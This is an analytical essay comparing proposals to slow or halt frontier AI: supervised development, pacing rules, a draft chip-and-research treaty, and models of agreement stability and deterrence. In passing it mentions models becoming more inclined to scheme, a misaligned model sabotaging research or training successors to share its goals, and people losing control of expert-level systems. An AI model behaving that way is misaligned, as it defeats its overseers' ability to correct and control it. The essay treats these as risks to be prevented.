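To make joint approval possible, Plan A requires "total research transparency", under which anyone could see almost everything an AI company's researchers see, including training code and experimental results, but not the model weights. A METR researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that when METR assessed the risk at several AI companies, it had to decide in advance which questions to ask, justify each one and wait for an official answer. With full transparency, the researcher argues, outsiders could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about and check directly whether a company was following a rule. The companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

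Governments that can see a danger still have to decide what to do about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would make AI work visible but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how a system for slowing AI development might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model subtly smarter. By the time American officials have asked about it, companies in several countries have copied it. Months later, tests suggest that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme, and the US president has to persuade other leaders to undo it while dealing with a war and several unrelated disputes. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow the discovery of better methods by more than half. The scenario is hypothetical,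 but it shows why a simple ban on new training would be easier to run.

### How long an agreement would last

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, prefers it to Plan S mainly because he does not expect an agreement to last. He estimates a 35 to 40% chance that a deal would dissolve or become much less effective within five years, though he says the estimate is very uncertain. He thinks the two outcomes are about equally likely.

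The next table extends his estimate by assuming that the yearly chance of failure stays constant, at 8 to 10%.

| Years since the agreement | Chance that it has collapsed or become much weaker |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35–40% |
| 10 | 58–64% |
| 20 | 82–87% |
| 30 | 92–95% |

If this is roughly right, a 30-year halt would almost certainly fail early, and Plan A's agreement would probably fail before 2040. But the yearly risk of failure might fall as countries got used to the rules, and a weakened agreement could recover. Past arms control agreements have varied widely in how long they lasted. The American and Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

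Lifland argues that if the deal collapsed, Plan A would have achieved more than Plan S. After three years under Plan A, AI at or near expert level would already have done a lot of alignment research and helped governments make better decisions. Under Plan S, researchers would have had much weaker tools over the same period. Lifland also guesses, though not confidently, that better AI would help stabilise the agreement, for instance by improving the technology for checking compliance.

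Supporters of a longer stop doubt that expert-level AI would be safe to use. Dozens of companies would have to apply the precautions correctly for years, and companies have already made mistakes, such as training on a model's reasoning when they meant not to. Supporters also think today's AI is suited to running experiments quickly, whereas alignment may depend on a few deep ideas that nobody has had yet. They doubt that stronger AI would stabilise a deal, because a complete stop is a line everyone can recognise, and countries would have more to argue about once they agreed to cross it.

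Some critics hope that people would be wiser or cleverer after a long halt. One idea is to use the time to raise human intelligence, by genetic or other means. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied in the project's discussion that a large rise across the whole population would take at least 40 years, and that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already highly intelligent. Another commenter hoped that in a hundred years China and the United States might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. That is possible, but the halt would have to last through the years before relations improved that much.

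A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two considerations trade off. Suppose an agreement has a 60% chance of failing before anyone solves alignment. If it fails, the chance of catastrophe is 50% after a full stop, or 30% if expert-level AI has already helped with the research. If it holds, there is no catastrophe. A full stop then carries a 30% risk. Supervised development adds a risk, *x*, that people lose control of the expert-level systems, so its total risk is *x* + (1 − *x*) × 18%. It is safer than a full stop only if *x* is below about 15%. If the agreement had only a 30% chance of failing, *x* would have to be below about 7%. A more stable agreement therefore strengthens the case for a full stop. Lifland accepts this, saying that if the risk of failure were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better.

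Lifland also concedes that Plan S would be harder to get wrong at the start, when regulators are inexperienced. Even with a stable deal, he would want development to resume within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous during the halt.

### What builds up during a pause

A pause can make the restart more dangerous by creating an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that allows very fast progress when the pause ends. Nora Belrose raised this problem in 2023. The computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years. If chip development continued, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold over twenty years.

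Plan A would produce a much larger increase, because it deliberately builds more data centres while restricting new methods. The plan is for progress to come from bigger models whose reasoning people can read, since these are probably safer than smaller models with more efficient but unreadable reasoning. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the new data centres to flammable structures that people build to help them study a fire, which could be useful as long as the fire stayed under control.

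The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so multiplying compute by *C* multiplies the speed by roughly *C*^0.7. Davidson applies this to the compute growth expected under Plan A. The last column shows how long an explosion would take if the same explosion would have taken a year in 2030.

| If the deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
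|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 times | 1 times | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

An overhang of methods would also build up as researchers published new algorithms and governments banned the dangerous ones. A country that left the agreement could start using every banned algorithm at once. The prospect of that sudden lead would make each side more afraid that the other was about to leave.

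Plan A is designed so that the chips would not outlast the agreement. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres.

Davidson doubts that governments would do this in time, or at all. If an explosion took two weeks, a delay of a few days in detecting it could be too long. The cheating country might also copy its best model elsewhere before the attack. The victim would have little reason to carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return and still be behind. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up much of the economy.

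How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous an explosion would be anyway. Davidson accepts that if it already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra data centres could create a new danger. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be a major cause of the risk, since much depends on how well people understand alignment by then. That may be right if the research is nearly finished when the deal collapses, but otherwise a two-week explosion would leave no time to finish it.

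Davidson would start the other way round, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting methods improve slowly. If this were a mistake, governments could build more data centres later, but destroying existing ones would be much harder. But better methods are easy to copy, so progress would leak to secret projects more readily. Despite these doubts, Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

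A long halt would have the same problem unless it covered chips as well as training. Another contributor to the AI Futures Project discussion suggested destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. They guessed that rebuilding this industry and training new frontier models would take 10 to 20 years, so countries would have time to negotiate again if the agreement failed. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a small hidden stock of chips would give its owner a bigger advantage if nobody else had many.

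### Whether research needs stronger models

Belrose's other objection was that a pause would damage alignment research. Researchers make progress by trying an idea on a model, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. A pause in 2023 would have left them with models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Belrose compared this with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and relied mostly on theory. MIRI led much of that work and later called it a failure. Practical methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback did much better once researchers had capable models to use them on.

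Events since 2023 support part of this argument. Anthropic found the biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, and learned to reduce it, by working with a model that could break into real computer systems. Researchers limited to GPT-4 would have had little chance to study anything similar. Stronger models can also do some of the research, at least on problems where they can measure their progress.

But a halt now would leave researchers with much more to study than a halt in 2023 would have. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. The hacking incidents make that claim hard to defend for the models of late 2026. Researchers could spend years studying these models' faults without needing a stronger model, and they would no longer have to start again every few months when a new model came out.

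The objection would become more serious later in a long halt. Researchers might fix every fault they could find in existing models and still not know whether their methods would work on more capable ones. The only direct test would be to train a slightly more capable model under close supervision. A halt that allowed such tests would start to resemble Plan A, though at a much slower pace.

Belrose also expected AI to improve gradually without interference, so that well-tested systems could help people align the next generation. This was a reason to avoid a pause, which might be followed by a sudden jump. But progress may already have doubled in speed, so leaving developers alone no longer looks like a reliable way to keep it gradual.

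### Slowing companies down

Pacing is less drastic than either plan and could begin in one country. In their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked for the means to slow automated AI research, and Amodei argued for using them in his September essay. According to Gan's summary of the essay, slower progress could add a year or two for work on alignment, interpretability and testing. Amodei also argued that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

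The AI Futures Project worked out four possible rules in the week after the employees' letter. It calls them tentative.

| Rule | Example | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They can prepare training data and save it for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
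| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Each company stays below a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

The group would begin with the pause because it needs the least preparation. Governments could then replace it with minimum shares or the rule about older models, and move to a limit on risk once they had competent assessors.

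A problem with the minimum share for safety research is that much of this research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would address this by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used its safety compute to improve its products would be funding improvements for its competitors too. If the rules required too much publication, though, companies might keep their most advanced models out of the research, which would make it less useful.

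Besides slowing progress, the rule about older models delays the moment when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The rule has the largest effect if AI research is speeding itself up. People who doubt this might accept the rule because they would expect it to change little.

The group estimates that American rules alone could gain at most a year or so, based on how fast it expects China to catch up. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods. An international agreement could gain years or even decades, but it would face the same problems of trust and stability as Plan A. American rules could also come first, giving regulators some practice before an international agreement.

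The group disagrees about when to start strong measures. When its members wrote in August, their median forecasts for AI that fully automates coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. All of them wanted some moderate pacing immediately and strong measures by the time AI fully automates coding, but only some thought strong measures were already clearly worthwhile.

### How much safety a year could buy

Gan uses a model to test whether a year of delay could be enough. It covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed in the AI Futures Project's example. In the model, the government promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so companies have 30 months in total.

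Without any safety research, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, so the hazard must fall by a factor of about 57, which takes log₂ 57, or 5.8, halvings. If companies used all their compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction 17.2 months.

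That fits within 30 months, but companies also have to develop the model. Gan proposes that they spend the first 12 months entirely on safety and then follow the original development path a year late. Because their compute doubles every six months, they would have four times as much by then. They could repeat the original work with an eighth of their compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

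The result is an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but the two figures are based on different levels of productivity in safety research. The 8% figure is for research that is only 69% as productive as in Gan's main scenario, the lowest level at which this policy can keep both promises. At the main scenario's productivity, the risk under this policy would be 2%.

#### Where the numbers come from

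Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 12-month limit, the three companies and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's illustration. Gan chose other values, including how fast compute grows, how companies divide it and how much of the danger comes from running models rather than training new ones. Gan set the ceiling at the level one policy could meet with a delay of exactly one year.

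The most important assumption in Gan's model is how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured this, so Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause with ordinary spending on safety, which requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Because the model assumes that a year of research would reduce the risk, it can't be evidence for that claim.

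Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models fully protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as models improved, the policy would require more productive research than in the main scenario.

Gan's model is still useful for comparing a pause now with a pause later. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when AI models are more dangerous and can do more of the research. Under Gan's main assumptions, pausing at the beginning is best and would lower the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research instead became three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge lost its value, pausing after about nine months would be best. But waiting would lower the risk only from 30% to 27%. Waiting too long could be worse than not pausing at all, because the existing AI models would already be dangerous to keep running.

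#### When a short delay stops being enough

In Gan's model, safety research takes at least 17.2 months divided by its productivity. The following times extend this calculation to much lower productivity.

| Productivity compared with Gan's main scenario | Minimum time to meet the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years |
| 25% | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 14 years |
| 5% | 29 years |

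The strictness of the ceiling matters much less. A ceiling 50 times as strict would require another 5.6 halvings, which would roughly double each of these times.

American rules that delay development by a year could meet Gan's ceiling only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as in the main scenario. With a ten-year agreement, it would need to be about 14% as productive, and with a 30-year halt, about 5%. These minimums apply to AI that outperforms top experts, and superintelligence would probably require more.

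Someone who thinks researchers are making steady progress can therefore reasonably reject the fifth premise and prefer slower development or a limited pause. But if the field hardly knows where to begin, as MIRI believes, a pause of a year or two would probably achieve very little. If the research made no progress at all, even a 30-year halt would only postpone the danger.

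## Whether a halt could be agreed and enforced

A halt on frontier AI could fail even if nearly every government wanted it, because one country with hidden chips might build what the others had agreed not to. The sixth premise is that countries can agree on a long halt and enforce it. This requires inspectors who could find such a project and governments with good enough reasons not to start one. Scher and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

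### What the draft treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. Other powerful countries could join the council later. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join the coalition, some under threat of sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

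The limits on training use FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform.

| Calculation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine |
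| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would have covered models that already existed in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They set the compute threshold low on purpose because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and later methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

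People could keep using existing models, including general-purpose assistants and coding agents. This part of the design is now out of date, because it rested on a judgement from August 2025 that running the models of the time would not do much to advance AI research. By October 2026, METR was attributing most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can do much to advance research, inspectors must control how people use them as well as how companies train new ones, and that this would be more intrusive. A treaty signed now would have to restrict today's best models or require close monitoring of their use.

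#### Counting the chips

Inspectors would count chips in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Anyone with a connected group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to give the technical body a register of the type, number and location of these chips. The country would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

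At the declared sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running permitted models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

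The plan for finding chips starts with the largest groups, and its deadlines nearly match the time each group would need to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Time to reach the banned level | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the power lines and waste heat of a site with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily anyone could find a site with 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. To find those, governments would depend on sales records, informants and undercover purchases.

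#### Violators and outsiders

If a member suspected a secret project, inspectors could demand entry within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. This is a serious weakness in a treaty meant mainly to reassure each country about the other, although a veto would look very suspicious and both countries would have their own spies.

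Penalties would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort against a project aimed at superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The same penalties would apply to countries outside the treaty, which would also find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment.

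The treaty therefore relies on the threat of force, as deterrence by sabotage does, though it adds agreed limits and inspections. The threat is believable against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, the two countries best able to build superintelligence. An appeal to the UN Security Council would achieve little because both have vetoes there. Even weak countries can resist pressure, and Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons programme despite sanctions.

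### The chips that inspectors miss

Like a halt, Plan A, the proposal for supervised development, would require governments to find existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of the chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and governments could find many of the others through the customer records of a few companies.

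Suppose a country owned ten million H100-equivalents and hid 1.5% of them, or 150,000. The hidden hardware could reach the treaty's training limit in about two hours. In a year it could do about 4,700 times as much computation as the limit allows for one model.

The chips would be hard to hide. They would draw about 105 megawatts on their own, so the country would probably have to divide them among many small sites. Training one model across scattered sites is harder, and the treaty would ban research on how to do it. AI chips are also useful for only a few years, so the country would need a secret supply of new ones. That may be possible, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

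A large training run is a long way from superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. That may be enough time for Plan A, which aims to finish by 2040. A 30-year halt would give the secret programme much more time, though spies and informants would also have longer to find it.

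The estimate depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. A secret programme with 1.5% of the world's chips would have 67 times less computing power than one with all of them. At that rate, better methods would make up the difference in just under four years. Progress would be slower if everybody else had stopped looking for better methods, because the secret programme would have to find them itself.

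### Stopping the research as well

Even slow improvement in methods adds up over a long halt. The next table shows how many chips using today's methods a single chip could match if methods improved at the usual rate or at some fraction of it.

| Rate of improvement | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 59,000 | 200 trillion |
| Half | 240 | 14 million |
| A quarter | 16 | 3,800 |
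| A tenth | 3 | 27 |

Methods can't keep improving forever, so the largest figures shouldn't be taken literally. But even if methods improved at a quarter of the usual rate, after 30 years the 16 chips that anyone may own would do as much as about 61,000 do today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten argues that once a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can work, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

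Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which equals about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could make the limits unsafe with little warning. AI built with different methods might need far fewer chips from the start.

The draft treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose systems more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They would also protect informants and offer them asylum.

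Scher and colleagues think restricting AI research is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments have also restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anybody produces it. After the Cold War, an international centre gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

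AI research would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, but someone with a new idea about training may need only a computer and some time, and millions of people already know the basics of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. An American court might also reject the ban. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech.

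Tracking researchers also misses a growing part of the research, because AI models now do much of it. A government could have thousands of copies of a permitted model look for better training methods without hiring any specialists, and interviews would not reveal this. Inspectors would need to know what the permitted models were working on, including in places where military secrecy makes access hardest.

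#### Dismantling the chip industry

Destroying chips and chip factories would slow any country that broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they think governments can track chips well enough, and because people would lose the safe uses of AI.

Their choice is reasonable if inspections work. Otherwise, a small hidden stock of chips could remain a danger even after the declared ones are destroyed. Inspectors would also have to keep visiting factories that make other kinds of chips. Dismantling the industry would give little protection against a method of developing AI that needs hardly any chips.

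Less drastic measures include limits on yearly chip production, which the draft would let the Executive Council set. The United States and China could also install switches that let each disable the other's chips, or build chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their permission. Scher and colleagues think ideal versions of such controls would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

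### When stopping serves a country's own interest

Many critics think a halt is impossible because each country would do better by continuing, whatever its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which two countries each choose to race or pause.

If neither country loses control of the AI, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If either loses control, both suffer a harm *C*. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, especially when the uncertainty about the result, σ, is low, so that the result closely follows the countries' abilities.

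If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*q* − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a country should pause even if its rival races. The next table applies both formulas to equally capable rivals.

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
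|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | *C* of at least 1.6 | *C* of at least 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both countries race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both stop without a treaty. Between those values, each stops only if it trusts the other to stop, so inspections and diplomacy could determine whether they do.

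Unequal rivals can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the winner takes all, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. For any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has little to gain from the extra risk, and the other country races because pausing would almost guarantee defeat.

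The game shows that self-interest doesn't always favor racing. Anyone who expects extinction could easily put *C* above 10. But under the game's "pause", one country still wins safely, and each has a fair chance of being the winner. A halt of decades would postpone the prize until long after today's leaders had left office, which makes stopping less attractive than the game suggests.

The results also depend on leaders accepting that the danger is large. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, but governments act on their own estimates. If a government thought racing carried only a 1% risk and gave the same gain in speed, the 1.6 in the top row would become 38. Roussel and colleagues note that they treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may have different interests from the country as a whole.

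### How long a country would have to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines an agreement that either side might secretly break. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other when both stop improving their AI systems. The leader's advantage in ability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months.

If the follower secretly restarts its programme on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waits a year, it has four times as many chips and needs only 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader has to detect the violation and restart its own programme within that time. It therefore has less time to respond the longer the agreement has lasted.

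The follower's decision depends on what it expects to gain. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the follower's chance of escaping detection is *q*, cheating is worth

3.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*).

Violating the halt is no better than complying if the probability *q* of going undetected is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. If inspectors make *m* discoveries a month on average, they miss a violation for *w* months with probability e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.

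Monitoring also costs each country 27*m*. Each gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will accept an *m* above 0.056. At that level the response time must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of pause, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Conditions | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
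|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | Never |

Matching safety research makes complying safer, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, so a response time of 5.4 months is enough. Cheaper monitoring lets both countries pay for more of it. Gan assumes a pause of 36 months, and the 31.8 in that row marks the month after which too little of the pause remains for a cheat to overtake before the planned restart, not the point where deterrence fails. In a longer pause, the same equations put that point at about month 37.

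These dates are only illustrative. Gan chose the values of winning and surviving without evidence, and other values would change every date. The reason for the decline, an overhang of chips that grows during the pause, is much better supported than its timing.

The monitoring in this example is enough to deter cheating, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for. A 68% success rate might be acceptable in an ordinary trade agreement, but not when a single success could end in extinction.

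Extreme danger from AI also makes cooperation harder to sustain in this game, because the punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. If a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the victim would rather keep waiting, and the cheat knows it. Using the risks from the AI Futures Project's example, Gan finds that cooperation can hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4. The draft treaty relies instead on sabotage and military strikes, which don't require the victim to build dangerous AI but could start a war.

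### A treaty that also stops the growth of chips

A decades-long halt could not rely on this kind of deterrence if computing power kept doubling. Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about five weeks after five years and about a day after ten. Chip production could hardly grow that fast for so long, but slower growth would only delay the problem.

If countries made only enough chips to replace old ones, growth in the chip stock would no longer shorten the response time. With the other inputs unchanged, the response time would stay at about 15 months, more than twice what the base case requires. The draft treaty allows such a freeze but doesn't require it, since the Executive Council could also permit modest growth.

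Better methods would restart AI progress, because they let the same chips do more. The following estimates assume a fixed number of chips and that a threefold improvement in methods has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

| Rate of improvement in methods | How long cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Usual rate | 2 years |
| Half | 4.5 years |
| A quarter | 9 years |
| A tenth | 24 years |

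A treaty that stops chip growth therefore avoids the problem only if it also stops most of the research. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect ideas, so how long a halt lasts may depend on the limits on research, the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

Good inspections would help more than these figures suggest. Gan assumes that a country can secretly restart its whole programme, but under the draft treaty foreign inspectors would be watching most of its chips. With only 1.5% of its chips, the follower would take almost three years to catch up instead of 15 months. Such a slow violation would be easier to deter, and governments could try sanctions before using force.

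### Political will

In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to accept their treaty. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. Roussel and colleagues think concern is already rising. They point to opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results with the US government, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries at a British summit expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

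That evidence shows governments can react quickly to warnings, but none of those measures stopped anyone from building a stronger model. Concern has not always led to stricter rules either. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the 2026 bill in Washington to ban superintelligence had little prospect of passing. The polls also mostly measure American opinion, which is weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing would accept.

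China has signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in 2024 it reached an understanding with the United States on limiting AI's control over nuclear weapons. Its interest in a halt is harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten expects China to welcome an agreement because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. That is a good argument for Plan A, under which both countries would get equally capable AI, but a halt could leave China behind for decades. In Gan's game, if the leader could expect 55% of the control after a race rather than 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement can last only until month 10.8.

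American leaders have the opposite worry, that a halt would give up the US technological lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would do this. Terms that reassured one country could therefore put off the other, even if both feared superintelligence.

They suggest building up to the treaty in stages. The two governments might begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They could then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, warn each other before large training runs and test methods of inspection. Limits on training would come later, with other countries joining as the system proved effective.

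Each step would be useful even if the next one failed, and governments could take the first ones without believing that superintelligence will kill everyone. But the steps could take too long. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the first START treaty in 1991, and advanced AI, unlike nuclear warheads in those years, is getting easier to build every year. If AI systems become superhuman at AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, a halt would have to be put in place far faster, perhaps after an accident frightening enough to make the governments involved skip most of the steps.

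## What harm a halt could do

A halt could prevent an AI catastrophe and still leave the world worse off, for example if enforcing it led to a nuclear war or a global dictatorship. The seventh premise is that a halt would do less harm than it prevents. Carlsmith, who supports restraint but takes the objections to it seriously, gives the most balanced account of the harm a halt could do.

Carlsmith begins with an ideal halt, which every country obeys and which governments start and stop sensibly. The only harm it does is through delay, because people go on dying of other causes and something else might destroy humanity first. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. He thinks another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI enough. The reduction needed is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and the lower figure applies to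 someone who cares mostly about future generations.

Suppose ten years of research cut the risk from 30% to 10%, and the next twenty cut it only to 8%. The risk falls by two percentage points a year over the first decade, which easily justifies the wait. After that it falls by only a tenth of a point a year, which just barely offsets the danger of other catastrophes during the wait. Carlsmith expects a wise world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years and perhaps much longer. He criticises advocates who would halt AI over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk would fall.

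Most of the harms that worry him come from enforcement. Actual governments would have to impose a halt on people who didn't want it, and they would make mistakes.

### Power over the world's chips

To enforce a halt, somebody has to know where the world's AI chips are and be able to turn them off. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that the harm from a slowdown depends on how governments carry it out. It could go beyond a delay that hardly matters in the long run, which is all that people often weigh against a large risk of extinction. Whoever ran a system strict enough to control the world's compute would hold great power. They might use it to deny chips to political opponents, or keep a secret stock and build superintelligence alone.

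Carlsmith shares this worry, though not about ordinary national regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an airliner without building airliners, and several companies still compete. Countries have no neutral regulator over them. To approve new AI systems jointly, the United States and China might have to merge their work into one project, or one of them might become strong enough to decide for everybody, and in either case the people who approved the AI would also control it.

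Dean Ball, the main author of the White House's AI Action Plan, opposed a ban on superintelligence in a debate that The Cognitive Revolution published as *Superintelligence*. As Carlsmith understands Ball's argument, people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe, so restricting AI means handing its development to a single project. Carlsmith replies that drug companies experiment under regulation without merging into one project. This reply supports national rules but does little to support an international halt, because he agrees that there is no neutral regulator at the international level.

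Limits on research would be more intrusive than limits on chips. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to detect secret work on better training methods with high confidence would quickly become "extremely scary in itself". A halt of a few years could perhaps manage without this surveillance, but a halt of decades would need it because better methods would let small hidden stocks of chips do more and more.

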